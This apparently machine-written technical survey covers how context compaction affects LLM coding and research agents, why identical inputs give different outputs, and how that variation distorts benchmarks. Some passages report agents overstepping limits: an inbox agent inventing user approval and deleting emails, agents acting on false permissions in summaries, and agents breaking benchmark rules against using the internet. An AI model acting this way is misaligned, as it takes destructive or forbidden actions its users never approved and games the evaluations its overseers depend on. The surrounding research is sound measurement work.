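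Prohibitions may be especially easy to lose. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models obey prohibitions less often as a conversation grows, even without compaction, while compliance with instructions to do something holds up better. One possible reason is that following a positive instruction leaves examples in the model's replies for it to copy later, while obeying a prohibition leaves none. The study favors competition for attention as the explanation, but its results can't rule out that these examples also contribute to the difference.

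The inbox agent broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just restated it. In one case it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails.

A summary can also contain an approval that the user never gave or has since withdrawn. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found such false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries from two small open models on artificial tasks. In one task, a person approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed the approval, and the agent made the change in two of four runs. Across 120 runs that started from summaries with false permissions, replacing those sentences with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7. In a later set of 48 runs,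 the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11.

Chu also planted a false approval and then added the correct permissions after the summary, which only partly solved the problem. A list of constraints could fail in the same way if the summary above it contradicts it. A delete tool that runs only after the user approves would have prevented all 13 violations in the inbox experiment, whatever was in the agent's context (a later section covers such checks).

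## Why do benchmark scores often hold up under compaction?

An agent can lose its user's rules during compaction and still get the same benchmark score. Salle and colleagues found both effects in one set of experiments, using models at or near the frontier in early 2026 and tasks long enough to trigger compaction naturally. They ran every agent in the same open-source harness, OpenCode, so differences in tools or system prompts couldn't affect the comparison. GPT-5.3-Codex had a context window of 400,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had about a million.

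The agents worked on three benchmarks:

- PaperBench, where the agent had up to 10 hours to reimplement a machine-learning paper, and a language model graded the code against a rubric without running it. The researchers used three of the 20 papers.
- ProgramBench, where the agent had six hours to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it could run but not read. The score is the share of tests the new program passes. The main results cover two programs, both file managers.
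- PostTrainBench, where the agent had 10 hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do better on a given test. The researchers used six combinations of model and test.

### Compacting early or late

The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A lower threshold means more compactions, and so more chances to lose information. The table shows the average number of compactions per run across the three benchmarks and the threshold's effect on PaperBench scores, which range from 0 to 1.

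| Model | Compactions at 160K | At 260K | At 380K | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 | no measurable change |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | no measurable change |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.38 at 160K, about 0.60 from 260K |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | too few compactions to tell |

GPT-5.3-Codex's ProgramBench score hardly changed with the threshold, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

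When Salle and colleagues grouped all their runs by number of compactions, GPT-5.4 showed no decline even after 16 or more, while GPT-5.3-Codex got worse from about eight onward. The number of compactions alone therefore can't explain GPT-5.3-Codex's result on PaperBench. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and recover more easily. The data also fit another explanation, that models with million-token windows may have had more training on continuing after a compaction.

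For the million-token models, 380,000 tokens is only 38% of the window, so the experiment never tested the usual setting of 90 to 95%. But at the 380,000-token threshold, Opus averaged fewer than one compaction per run, so its result is close to a comparison between some compaction and none.

A bigger problem is the small number of runs. With two runs per task and setting, a PaperBench average comes from about six runs and a ProgramBench average from about four. If repeated runs of the same task had a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the difference between two six-run averages would have a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/6) ≈ 0.06, and the experiment would usually miss a real effect smaller than about 0.11. The flat results for Opus and GPT-5.4 are therefore stronger evidence against a loss as large as GPT-5.3-Codex's than against a loss of five points.

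### Five ways to shorten the history

Salle and colleagues also kept the threshold at 160,000 tokens and changed the method. In the baseline, the model that does the task also writes the summary. The other four methods modify this:

- The harness clears old tool results after each turn, keeping about 40,000 tokens of the most recent ones, and still uses summaries when the context reaches the threshold.
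- The harness saves the full history to a file before compaction, and the summary tells the agent where to find it.
- The harness removes the model's reasoning from all but the last ten turns before the model writes the summary.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, writes the summary.

None of these beat the baseline by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. On PaperBench, some did much worse.

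| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool results cleared | close to baseline | close to baseline | close to baseline |
| Full history saved to a file | close to baseline | close to baseline | 0.24 |
| Old reasoning removed | no drop | 0.43 | no drop |
| Summary by Haiku 4.5 | close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

It's surprising that saving the full history didn't help, because the agent can open the file to recover anything the summary left out. Perhaps the agents rarely needed that information, or didn't notice it was missing. The drop for GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to explain, since this method takes no information away from the agent. It may be partly chance. The table compares four methods with the baseline for three models, and with about six runs per average, some of the gaps are probably larger than the true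 effects.

Opus worked well with Haiku's summaries, possibly because both models come from Anthropic, but the two OpenAI models lost 16 and 20 points with them. A developer who had tested Haiku as a cheaper compactor only with Opus would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

### What the agent can read again

Salle and colleagues call these benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal stays the same, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is in files. If a summary omits how a function works, the agent can read the function in its file. They contrast these benchmarks with a result from *Recursive Language Models*, in which a GPT-5 agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where an agent needs nearly all of the input to answer correctly.

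The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't vary where the agent's progress is stored. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts, including 79 web-search tasks and 96 coding tasks from SWE-bench. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then summarized the history in about 10% of its length, and the agent continued from the summary with only as many steps as the original run had left.

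In coding, success rose from 64.0% after the earliest compactions to 86.1% after the latest, while in search it fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. Later compactions covered more history in both cases, so the amount of history can't explain the difference. But a coding agent's repository contains more of the solution as the agent works, while a search agent's findings are only in its context.

To measure how much the repository contributes, the researchers also had the agent continue the coding tasks without any history or summary. The agent started from either the repository as the earlier steps had left it or the original one, with the same number of steps remaining.

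| Point of compaction | Original repository, no summary | Updated repository, no summary | Updated repository and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At the 75% point, the work in the repository added 56 percentage points and the summary another 14. At the 25% point, the summary made no real difference, perhaps because the history averaged only 2,300 tokens, so a 10% summary had little room for useful information. Each row covers only about 32 tasks, and the tasks differ between rows, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

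The choice of compactor also mattered less in coding than in search. The gap in success rate between the best and worst of the twelve compactors was about 15 points in coding, compared with 30 points in search. A weak summary evidently does less damage when the agent can check the files.

*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that a coding agent can lose much of its history and still score well. The method drops long tool results, shortens tool calls and reasoning, and keeps the task description and the latest turns in full, without writing a summary. The next compaction discards the previous shortened history, so all that remains from before the last two compactions is the task description and whatever the agent has repeated since. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% with this method and a threshold of 16,000 tokens. It solved 55.5%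 with summaries at the same threshold and 59.2% with its full history.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an agent goes back to the files when it notices an obvious gap, but not when a mostly correct summary leads it to assume it has everything it needs. This fits the earlier finding that unsupported entries in summaries can mislead an agent. However, the method also keeps the task description word for word, while the summary in Salle and colleagues' harness replaces it. Losing only its early work leaves an agent much better off than losing its instructions as well.

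### Clearing old tool results

Most of a coding agent's history is tool results, which are also the easiest part to get back. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. It compared two ways of shortening the history on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The other summarized 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged.

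| Model | Full history | Old results masked | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

In the first four rows, neither method differs significantly from the full history. These results are better evidence about small effects than those of Salle and colleagues, because using 500 tasks narrows the margin of error. For Qwen3-Coder, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of summaries runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.8. Both methods also cut costs by roughly half in most configurations.

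Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, in the last row, lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, and both losses are statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that neither method significantly reduces performance therefore holds for only four of the five configurations.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. Since both methods had about the same success rate, the extra turns mostly added cost.

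Masking needs tuning, though. When the researchers tried it in another harness, OpenHands, masking after ten turns did far worse, and masking matched summaries only when they kept the latest 58 results. They think this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, so ten turns contain less useful information.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports that clearing old tool calls and results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%, and by 39% when combined with a tool for saving notes to files. The announcement doesn't give the baseline score or the number of tasks. If the 29% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to about 52%.

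The 29% gain doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat results from the other two studies. Anthropic says that in a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out. If that also happened in the evaluation that produced the 29% gain, part of the gain came from agents being able to continue at all. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the baseline agents could already continue by using summaries, so clearing had less room to improve their results.

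### Rules that exist only in the context

An agent can't recover a rule by reading its own code. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In OpenCode, the summary replaces the message that contains these rules, so a rule remains in the context only if the summary repeats it.

On average, the first summary of a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65, even though the compaction prompt includes a request for constraints that should persist. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary contained, and it agreed well with a person who checked 110 of the summaries.

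GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing 2.73 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Opus. Opus also compacts less often, so the late summaries come mostly from the GPT models. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 in the averages above therefore reflects the change in the mix of models, not the gradual loss of rules within a run.

In the 44 real coding sessions from the previous section, summaries were about six times as likely to drop an instruction about how to work as they were to drop a feature requirement. A second judge from another company found more losses overall (24.5% instead of 19%) but the same contrast. Feature requirements are also easier to recover, because a half-built feature is visible in the code and an instruction such as "ask me before each commit" is not.

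It is less certain whether the agents then broke the missing rules. In the coding sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). If dropping a constraint had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. The whole gap comes from instructions about how to work, which agents violated in 4 of 7 cases when dropped and 3 of 19 when kept. For all other constraints, the rates were about the same, at 3 of 17 when dropped and 23 of 118 when kept. This is consistent with agents being able to recover most constraints but not instructions about how to work, though seven cases are far too few to establish it.

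ProgramBench gives equally weak evidence. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke a rule missing from the summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a rule still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). All 26 violations involved the internet rule. In 10 of its 12 runs with violations, Opus cheated before its first compaction, so a lost rule can't have been the reason in those runs. The GPT models mostly cheated after a summary had dropped the rule, but their summaries dropped most rules anyway. The violation could also have caused the omission, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary. Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

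Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether an agent broke a rule. When the researchers gave zero to every run that did, the average score fell as the number of compactions rose, from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average. But runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to cheat, and no model had more than three violations in any group of runs.

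### Why other studies found more harm

The context budget explains some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues varied it for Kimi K2.6 while keeping the tasks and summary method the same.

| Budget | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 59.2% | $0.40 |
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4% | $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5% | $0.26 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | $0.60 |

With budgets down to 32,000 tokens, the loss was within the margin of error, but at 8,000 tokens the agent solved far fewer tasks and cost more than with its full history. A few file reads can fill a context that small, and the agent may lose what it has read before it can use it. Min and colleagues found that compaction hurt results in AppWorld with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, mostly in or below the range where Kimi's results got worse.

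Compaction can also lower scores at larger budgets. GPT-5.3-Codex lost about 20 points on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens, while Kimi lost less than four on Terminal-Bench at 16,000. The effect depends on the model and the task, so no single token budget separates safe compaction from harmful.

Spare time probably also matters. An agent with 10 hours for a paper can spend 20 minutes rereading its code after each compaction without losing many points. In *CompAct-Bench*, an agent that repeated even a few steps could run out of steps before it finished. Among failed attempts, the share in which agents repeated work was 18 percentage points higher when the summary had left out something critical. Because of the strict step limit, the average success rate of 56.7% also overstates the harm from compaction, since a second attempt would sometimes need more steps than the first even with the full history.

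The scores also measure different things. PaperBench and ProgramBench give partial credit, so one broken feature lowers the score by a few points, whereas an AppWorld task either succeeds or fails. Min and colleagues found the largest losses in the share of tasks solved in every run, which an average score can hide. Salle and colleagues also exclude runs with no valid submission from their main averages. Such failures were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, though no compaction method consistently caused more of them. Wang and colleagues measured only whether constraints survived compaction and whether the model obeyed them, not task scores, so benchmark scores could have stayed the same even though compactors kept 17% of constraints.

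## Why does the same input give different outputs, and can that be stopped?

An agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task for four reasons:

- The model draws each token at random, so two calls with the same context can produce different text.
- The server can compute slightly different scores for the same context, so even at temperature 0 the top token isn't always the same.
- A company may update the model behind an unchanged name, and a new version of the harness may have a different system prompt or compaction threshold.
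- The agent's environment changes. A web search returns new results, a software package gets an update, or a test depends on the time of day.

The last two change the model or the text it reads, so better arithmetic on the server can't undo them. A developer who saves the exact text of every request can narrow down the cause. If the first difference between two runs is in a tool result or the system prompt, it came from the environment or the harness. If both runs sent identical text and got different replies, the cause is sampling, arithmetic or a changed model.

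Sampling is the easiest of these to control, because the draws aren't truly random. A program calculates them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, accepts a seed with each request. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a developer can get varied responses from different seeds and repeat any of them by reusing its seed, so the temperature can stay above 0. But this works only if the server computes the same probabilities each time, and by default it often doesn't.

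### Rounding and the order of addition

The fullest explanation of the numerical differences comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. It starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4, so the order of addition affects the total:

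(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4 → 1250 + 23.4 → 1270,

1230 + (23.4 + 23.4) → 1230 + 46.8 → 1280.

In one test, Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Small programs called kernels do this on the GPU, and each kernel divides the work in whatever way keeps the GPU busy. The best division depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers. If the row is 1230, 23.4, 23.4 and 23.4, their example works out like this:

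- In a batch of one row, the kernel splits the row between two processors. One adds 1230 + 23.4 and gets 1250, the other adds 23.4 + 23.4 and gets 46.8, and the total rounds to 1300.
- In a batch of four rows, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows. One processor adds the row from left to right and gets 1250, then 1270, then 1290.

The sum doesn't use any values from the other three rows, but their presence changes the result. On a real server, the batch size varies with the load, which depends on what other users are doing at that moment. By default, current servers lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch.

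Caching can have the same effect, which matters for agents because they send the same history again at every step. A server may process 100 tokens together and then the next 50 one at a time, or it may process all 150 together. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DETENT* that the two methods group the additions differently. An agent's next step could therefore depend on whether the server still has the earlier history in its cache.

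The timing of parallel threads is not normally the cause, though it is a common explanation. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if a kernel added their results in the order they finished, the total would vary at random. Such kernels exist, but Thinking Machines Lab found that generating text with a language model normally doesn't require any of them. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would give the same answers. Batching can also change the output on servers without GPUs.

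In at least one experiment, output varied even with no other requests in the batch. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran a single prompt repeatedly on an H100, a common data-center GPU. The output varied between runs with the default attention software and stopped varying when they switched that software off. They didn't identify the mechanism inside it, so thread timing may be the cause here. A developer who wants repeatable output has to test for this variation as well as for the effect of the batch.

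### From one token to a different run

Most rounding differences don't change the text, because the top token usually leads by more than the rounding difference. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In the H100 test, one token's score at step 280 was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which was enough to put a different token first. These are neighboring values in the 16-bit number format that Qi and colleagues used, so the difference was the smallest possible.

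Near ties are common enough to affect most long answers. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct completions, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

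A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so once two outputs differ by a single token, they soon have little in common. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* by running 350 chat requests through the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

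A changed token matters to an agent when it changes an action. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a function call, and changing the batch shape changed the call in two. About 99% of the calls stayed the same, which is close to the figure assumed in the earlier example, where two 400-step runs almost always diverged. Two changed calls are too few to establish a rate, though, and the text has more chances to diverge when an agent writes long reasoning before each action.

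The text of an output can change while the result stays the same. Xin and colleagues had two models solve 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with changed answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

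For the Qwen model, the load changed the text on 60% of the problems but the final answer on only 2.5%, and the average accuracy barely changed. These problems end after one answer, but an agent continues from the changed text, so a difference that is harmless at one step can still lead to different work later (the next section covers the spread in agents' scores).

### Fixing the order of addition

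The most direct remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order in every batch. In the attention step, for example, the model combines information from all earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and into a different number of parts in another. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel fixes the part size at 256 tokens, so it always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels throughout, all 1,000 of the Feynman completions were identical.

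The two main open-source serving programs now offer this as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting that works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. SGLang's version builds on the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab and works with features such as caching of earlier text, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). However, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's outputs with a fixed seed changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. The outputs stayed the same when every request sampled with a temperature.

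Batch-invariant kernels also don't help when the number of GPUs changes. A large model often runs on several GPUs that each compute part of a sum and then combine their totals, so changing the number of GPUs changes how the numbers are grouped. In the four-number example, one GPU that adds from left to right gets 1290, while two GPUs with two numbers each get 1300. Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK) keep the grouping the same on one GPU or several by always adding numbers in pairs, then adding the pairs' totals in pairs. With TBIK, one GPU would also compute (1230 + 23.4) + (23.4 + 23.4) and get 1300.

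*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) tested 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. With fixed seeds, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs to each competition mathematics problem, one for every combination. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to about 8, and adding TBIK, which the paper introduces, reduced it to one.

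Detent, the system from Xin and colleagues, keeps more of the ordinary fast kernels. They observed that many of these are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary when the server switches between kernels or settings as the batch changes. Detent analyzes the code that makes this choice, finds the few values through which the batch affects it, and holds them constant. It had to fix six values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before deployment, it also searches for the constants that make the model run fastest on the expected kind of traffic.

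### Fixing the batch, or checking the output

Another approach leaves the kernels unchanged and controls the shape of the batches they receive. Most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request gets the same result regardless of its position or the other requests in the batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, uses this property. It processes each prompt in a batch of one, then generates the replies in a batch fixed at 256 places, padding any that are empty.

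They support this with a proof and a test. The test compared each model's outputs for 32 prompts, run alone and in a batch. It generated at most eight tokens per prompt, and text often diverges only after hundreds of tokens, so matching text alone would be weak evidence. But the test also required the probability of each chosen token to match exactly, which is a much stricter condition.

Processing prompts one at a time is slow, so BlockLock from Qi and colleagues lets several prompts share a batch. In its main version, each batch has a fixed number of rows, and the server pads every row to a fixed width. The request that needs repeatable output stays in the same row. In tests on three kinds of GPU, that request's output never changed when the neighboring requests did. With ordinary padding to the length of the longest prompt, only 53% of pairs of runs matched.

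LLM-42 from Gond and colleagues lets the variation happen and then corrects it:

1. The server generates a set number of tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a separate pass that always has the same shape, and so the same order of addition.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the recomputation, and discards the rest.
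4. It replaces the stored calculations for the accepted tokens with the recomputed ones, then continues from there.

Only checked tokens reach the user. The check is fairly quick because a model can process many known tokens at once, while it has to generate new ones one at a time. In tests with 64 tokens per check, the server had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens, even when every request needed repeatable output.

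### What repeatable output costs

The next table compares the slowdowns each group measured. Latency is the time a user waits, and throughput is the number of tokens the server produces per second.

| Method | What stays the same | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang | order of addition in each kernel | 1.67 to 10.3 times normal latency per token (Xin and colleagues) |
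| TBIK with batch-invariant kernels | order of addition within and across GPUs | 22% to 63% more latency |
| CoRun | shape of the batch | 32.6 ms per generation step, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 in vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| BlockLock | number and width of the rows | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency than ordinary vLLM |
| LLM-42 | tokens after checking | 2% less throughput with one protected request in 11 |
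| Detent | choice of kernels | 1.04 to 1.17 times normal latency per token |

These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, and each group tested a system it had developed, so they don't give a reliable ranking. Qi and colleagues report that BlockLock was about three times as fast as a CoRun-style system, but they used batches of four requests, and CoRun pads every batch to 256 places. Zhao and colleagues, who developed CoRun, recommend it only for busy servers. They found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when there was a single active request and more than 64 places.

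The figure of 10.3 probably overstates how much the deterministic modes ordinarily slow a system down. Xin and colleagues measured some of their largest slowdowns in tests where requests arrived faster than the slower mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing. At loads that each system could sustain, two of the slower cases for the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. Thinking Machines Lab's early version finished 1,000 requests in 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM.

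Which requests slow down may matter more than the average slowdown. Gond and colleagues added a single request that needed repeatable output to ten ordinary ones in SGLang. SGLang's deterministic mode applied to the whole batch, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second, from 931 with 11 ordinary requests. LLM-42 checked only the one request and produced 911 tokens per second. This advantage disappears when every request needs repeatable output, and on one set of chat requests LLM-42 was then 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

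Agents gain a lot from caching because their histories are long. BlockLock doesn't yet work with the caching of earlier text, so an agent that resends 100,000 tokens at each step would have to reprocess them every time. Detent does, and its speed tests include conversations of several turns. But its constants suit a particular kind of traffic. In the worst case, constants that Xin and colleagues had tuned for short chats made a server 4.17 times as slow on long documents. Changing the constants can also change the output, so a developer has to keep them fixed across the runs being compared.

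### Models behind a commercial API

All of these remedies run on the server, so a developer who hosts an open model can turn them on, but one who uses a commercial API depends on the provider. Thinking Machines Lab noted in September 2025 that commercial APIs still gave varying answers at temperature 0, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which every hosted model tested showed variation.

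Setting a seed or a temperature of 0, where an API accepts one, controls only the sampling, so other users' requests can still change the batch. The provider would also have to keep its hardware and software the same, because CoRun, BlockLock and Detent guarantee identical output only for one model on one fixed setup. Moving a request to another type of GPU could change the reply even if the model stays the same.

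Developers can test an API by repeating a request, but a small test can miss rare changes. If a model picks a different command in 8 of every 1,000 calls, 100 repetitions have only about a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Repetitions in quick succession may also run under similar server loads, so it helps to spread them over busy and quiet hours. Variation appears much sooner in long outputs, as it did in the Feynman test.

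### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Small numerical differences can cause more problems during training than in ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, one program, the sampler, uses the model to generate attempts at a task. Another, the trainer, recomputes the probabilities of the tokens in those attempts and adjusts the model's weights. Companies use separate programs because generating text and training need different optimizations. Both programs have the same weights, but their kernels add numbers in different orders, so they compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

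The basic training rule shows why this matters:

θ′ = θ + μ · E[R(a) · ∇ log q(a)].

Here θ is the old weights, θ′ is the new weights, μ is the size of the adjustment, and R(a) is the reward for choosing token a. The trainer computes the token's probability, q(a), and ∇ log q(a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more likely. E is the average over tokens that the sampler drew with its own probabilities, p(a). The rule assumes that p and q are equal. If they aren't, the model learns from tokens that the trainer's version would have chosen more or less often.

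Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each term by q(a)/p(a), the trainer's probability for the token divided by the sampler's. If the sampler chose a token with probability 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.4, the weight is 0.8, so the token counts as if the sampler had chosen it 40% of the time.

Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. With ordinary kernels and no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. With importance weighting as the correction, training went smoothly, although the sampler and trainer still computed slightly different probabilities. Training also went smoothly without any correction when the two computed identical probabilities, but importance weighting takes less compute.

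Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a recipe that had caused training to collapse in earlier research. With ordinary kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. The model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the sampler and trainer matched exactly through step 600, and the reward reached 0.843. Detent increased the time per token by 18%. Because the recipe was chosen from a known case of collapse, the experiment doesn't show how often training collapses in general.

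The mismatch can also slow learning without causing a collapse. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics. Their sampler split the model across four GPUs, but their trainer didn't split its calculations this way. The final success rate was 60% with ordinary kernels, 68% with batch-invariant ones, and 73% when they added TBIK. Only TBIK made the sampler's and trainer's probabilities identical, because it also removes the effect of the GPU count. Training results vary from run to run for other reasons too, so confirming the size of these gains would take several repetitions.

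Others have since matched the two programs exactly, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* gives open instructions for doing so with Qwen3-1.7B. Zhang and colleagues expect the mismatch to be more severe in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A tiny difference in the scores used to choose those parts can send a token to a different one, and the probabilities then differ by much more than a rounding error.

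These training experiments mostly used mathematics problems with fairly short answers. Agents trained to fold or summarize their own histories produce much more text per run, so the mismatch can affect more tokens. Long runs also tend to leave only a few requests active at the end of a training step, when ordinary kernels split their sums the most. Xin and colleagues name agent training as their next target but haven't yet tested Detent on it.

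### Repeating a mistake exactly

Repeatable output is no more accurate than ordinary output. On the school mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.6% with SGLang's deterministic mode and 93.5% to 94.2% with Detent, about the same as without either. Fixing the order of addition makes the model choose the same token each time it meets a given near tie, but doesn't make that token more likely to be right.

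The earlier agent solves every task with probability 0.8, so its pass^3 is about 51% and its pass@3 is about 99%. If a developer fixes the seed, the arithmetic and the environment, every run of a task has the same outcome. About 80% of the tasks then succeed in all three runs and 20% fail in all three, so both measures become about 80%. The agent looks much more reliable by pass^3, although it hasn't become any better at the tasks. Retrying a failed task also stops working unless the developer changes the seed.

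A fixed seed can hide weaknesses in the same way. An agent that passes all its tests with one seed may fail some of them with another, so a developer measuring its reliability should still test several seeds. Repeatability is more useful for debugging, because the developer can reproduce the exact reply that went wrong and examine it.

The guarantee also covers only identical input. If a user writes "remove" instead of "delete", the model receives a different context and may choose a different action. A deterministic server will repeat that new action if it receives the same context again, but nothing in its design keeps the action close to the old one. Tool results often contain times, temporary file names and the order in which parallel jobs finished, so an agent's context can differ between runs within a few steps even when every reply from the model is repeatable. To reproduce a whole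 run, a developer also has to control what the tools return, for example by supplying the recorded results of the first run (a later section covers replay).

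## How does variation between runs distort evaluation and feedback?

Many benchmark scores come from running an agent once on each task, so a score can change by chance even when the agent has not. To measure this variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, both at each model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on every task, producing 60,000 trajectories.

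Depending on the configuration, the best and worst rounds were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 21.4% of the tasks in one round and 26.4% in another with the same harness and settings. The median standard deviation between rounds was 1.5 points. At that standard deviation, two rounds of the same configuration would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time.

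Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation in any configuration, and increased it in some. It also made one model worse. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

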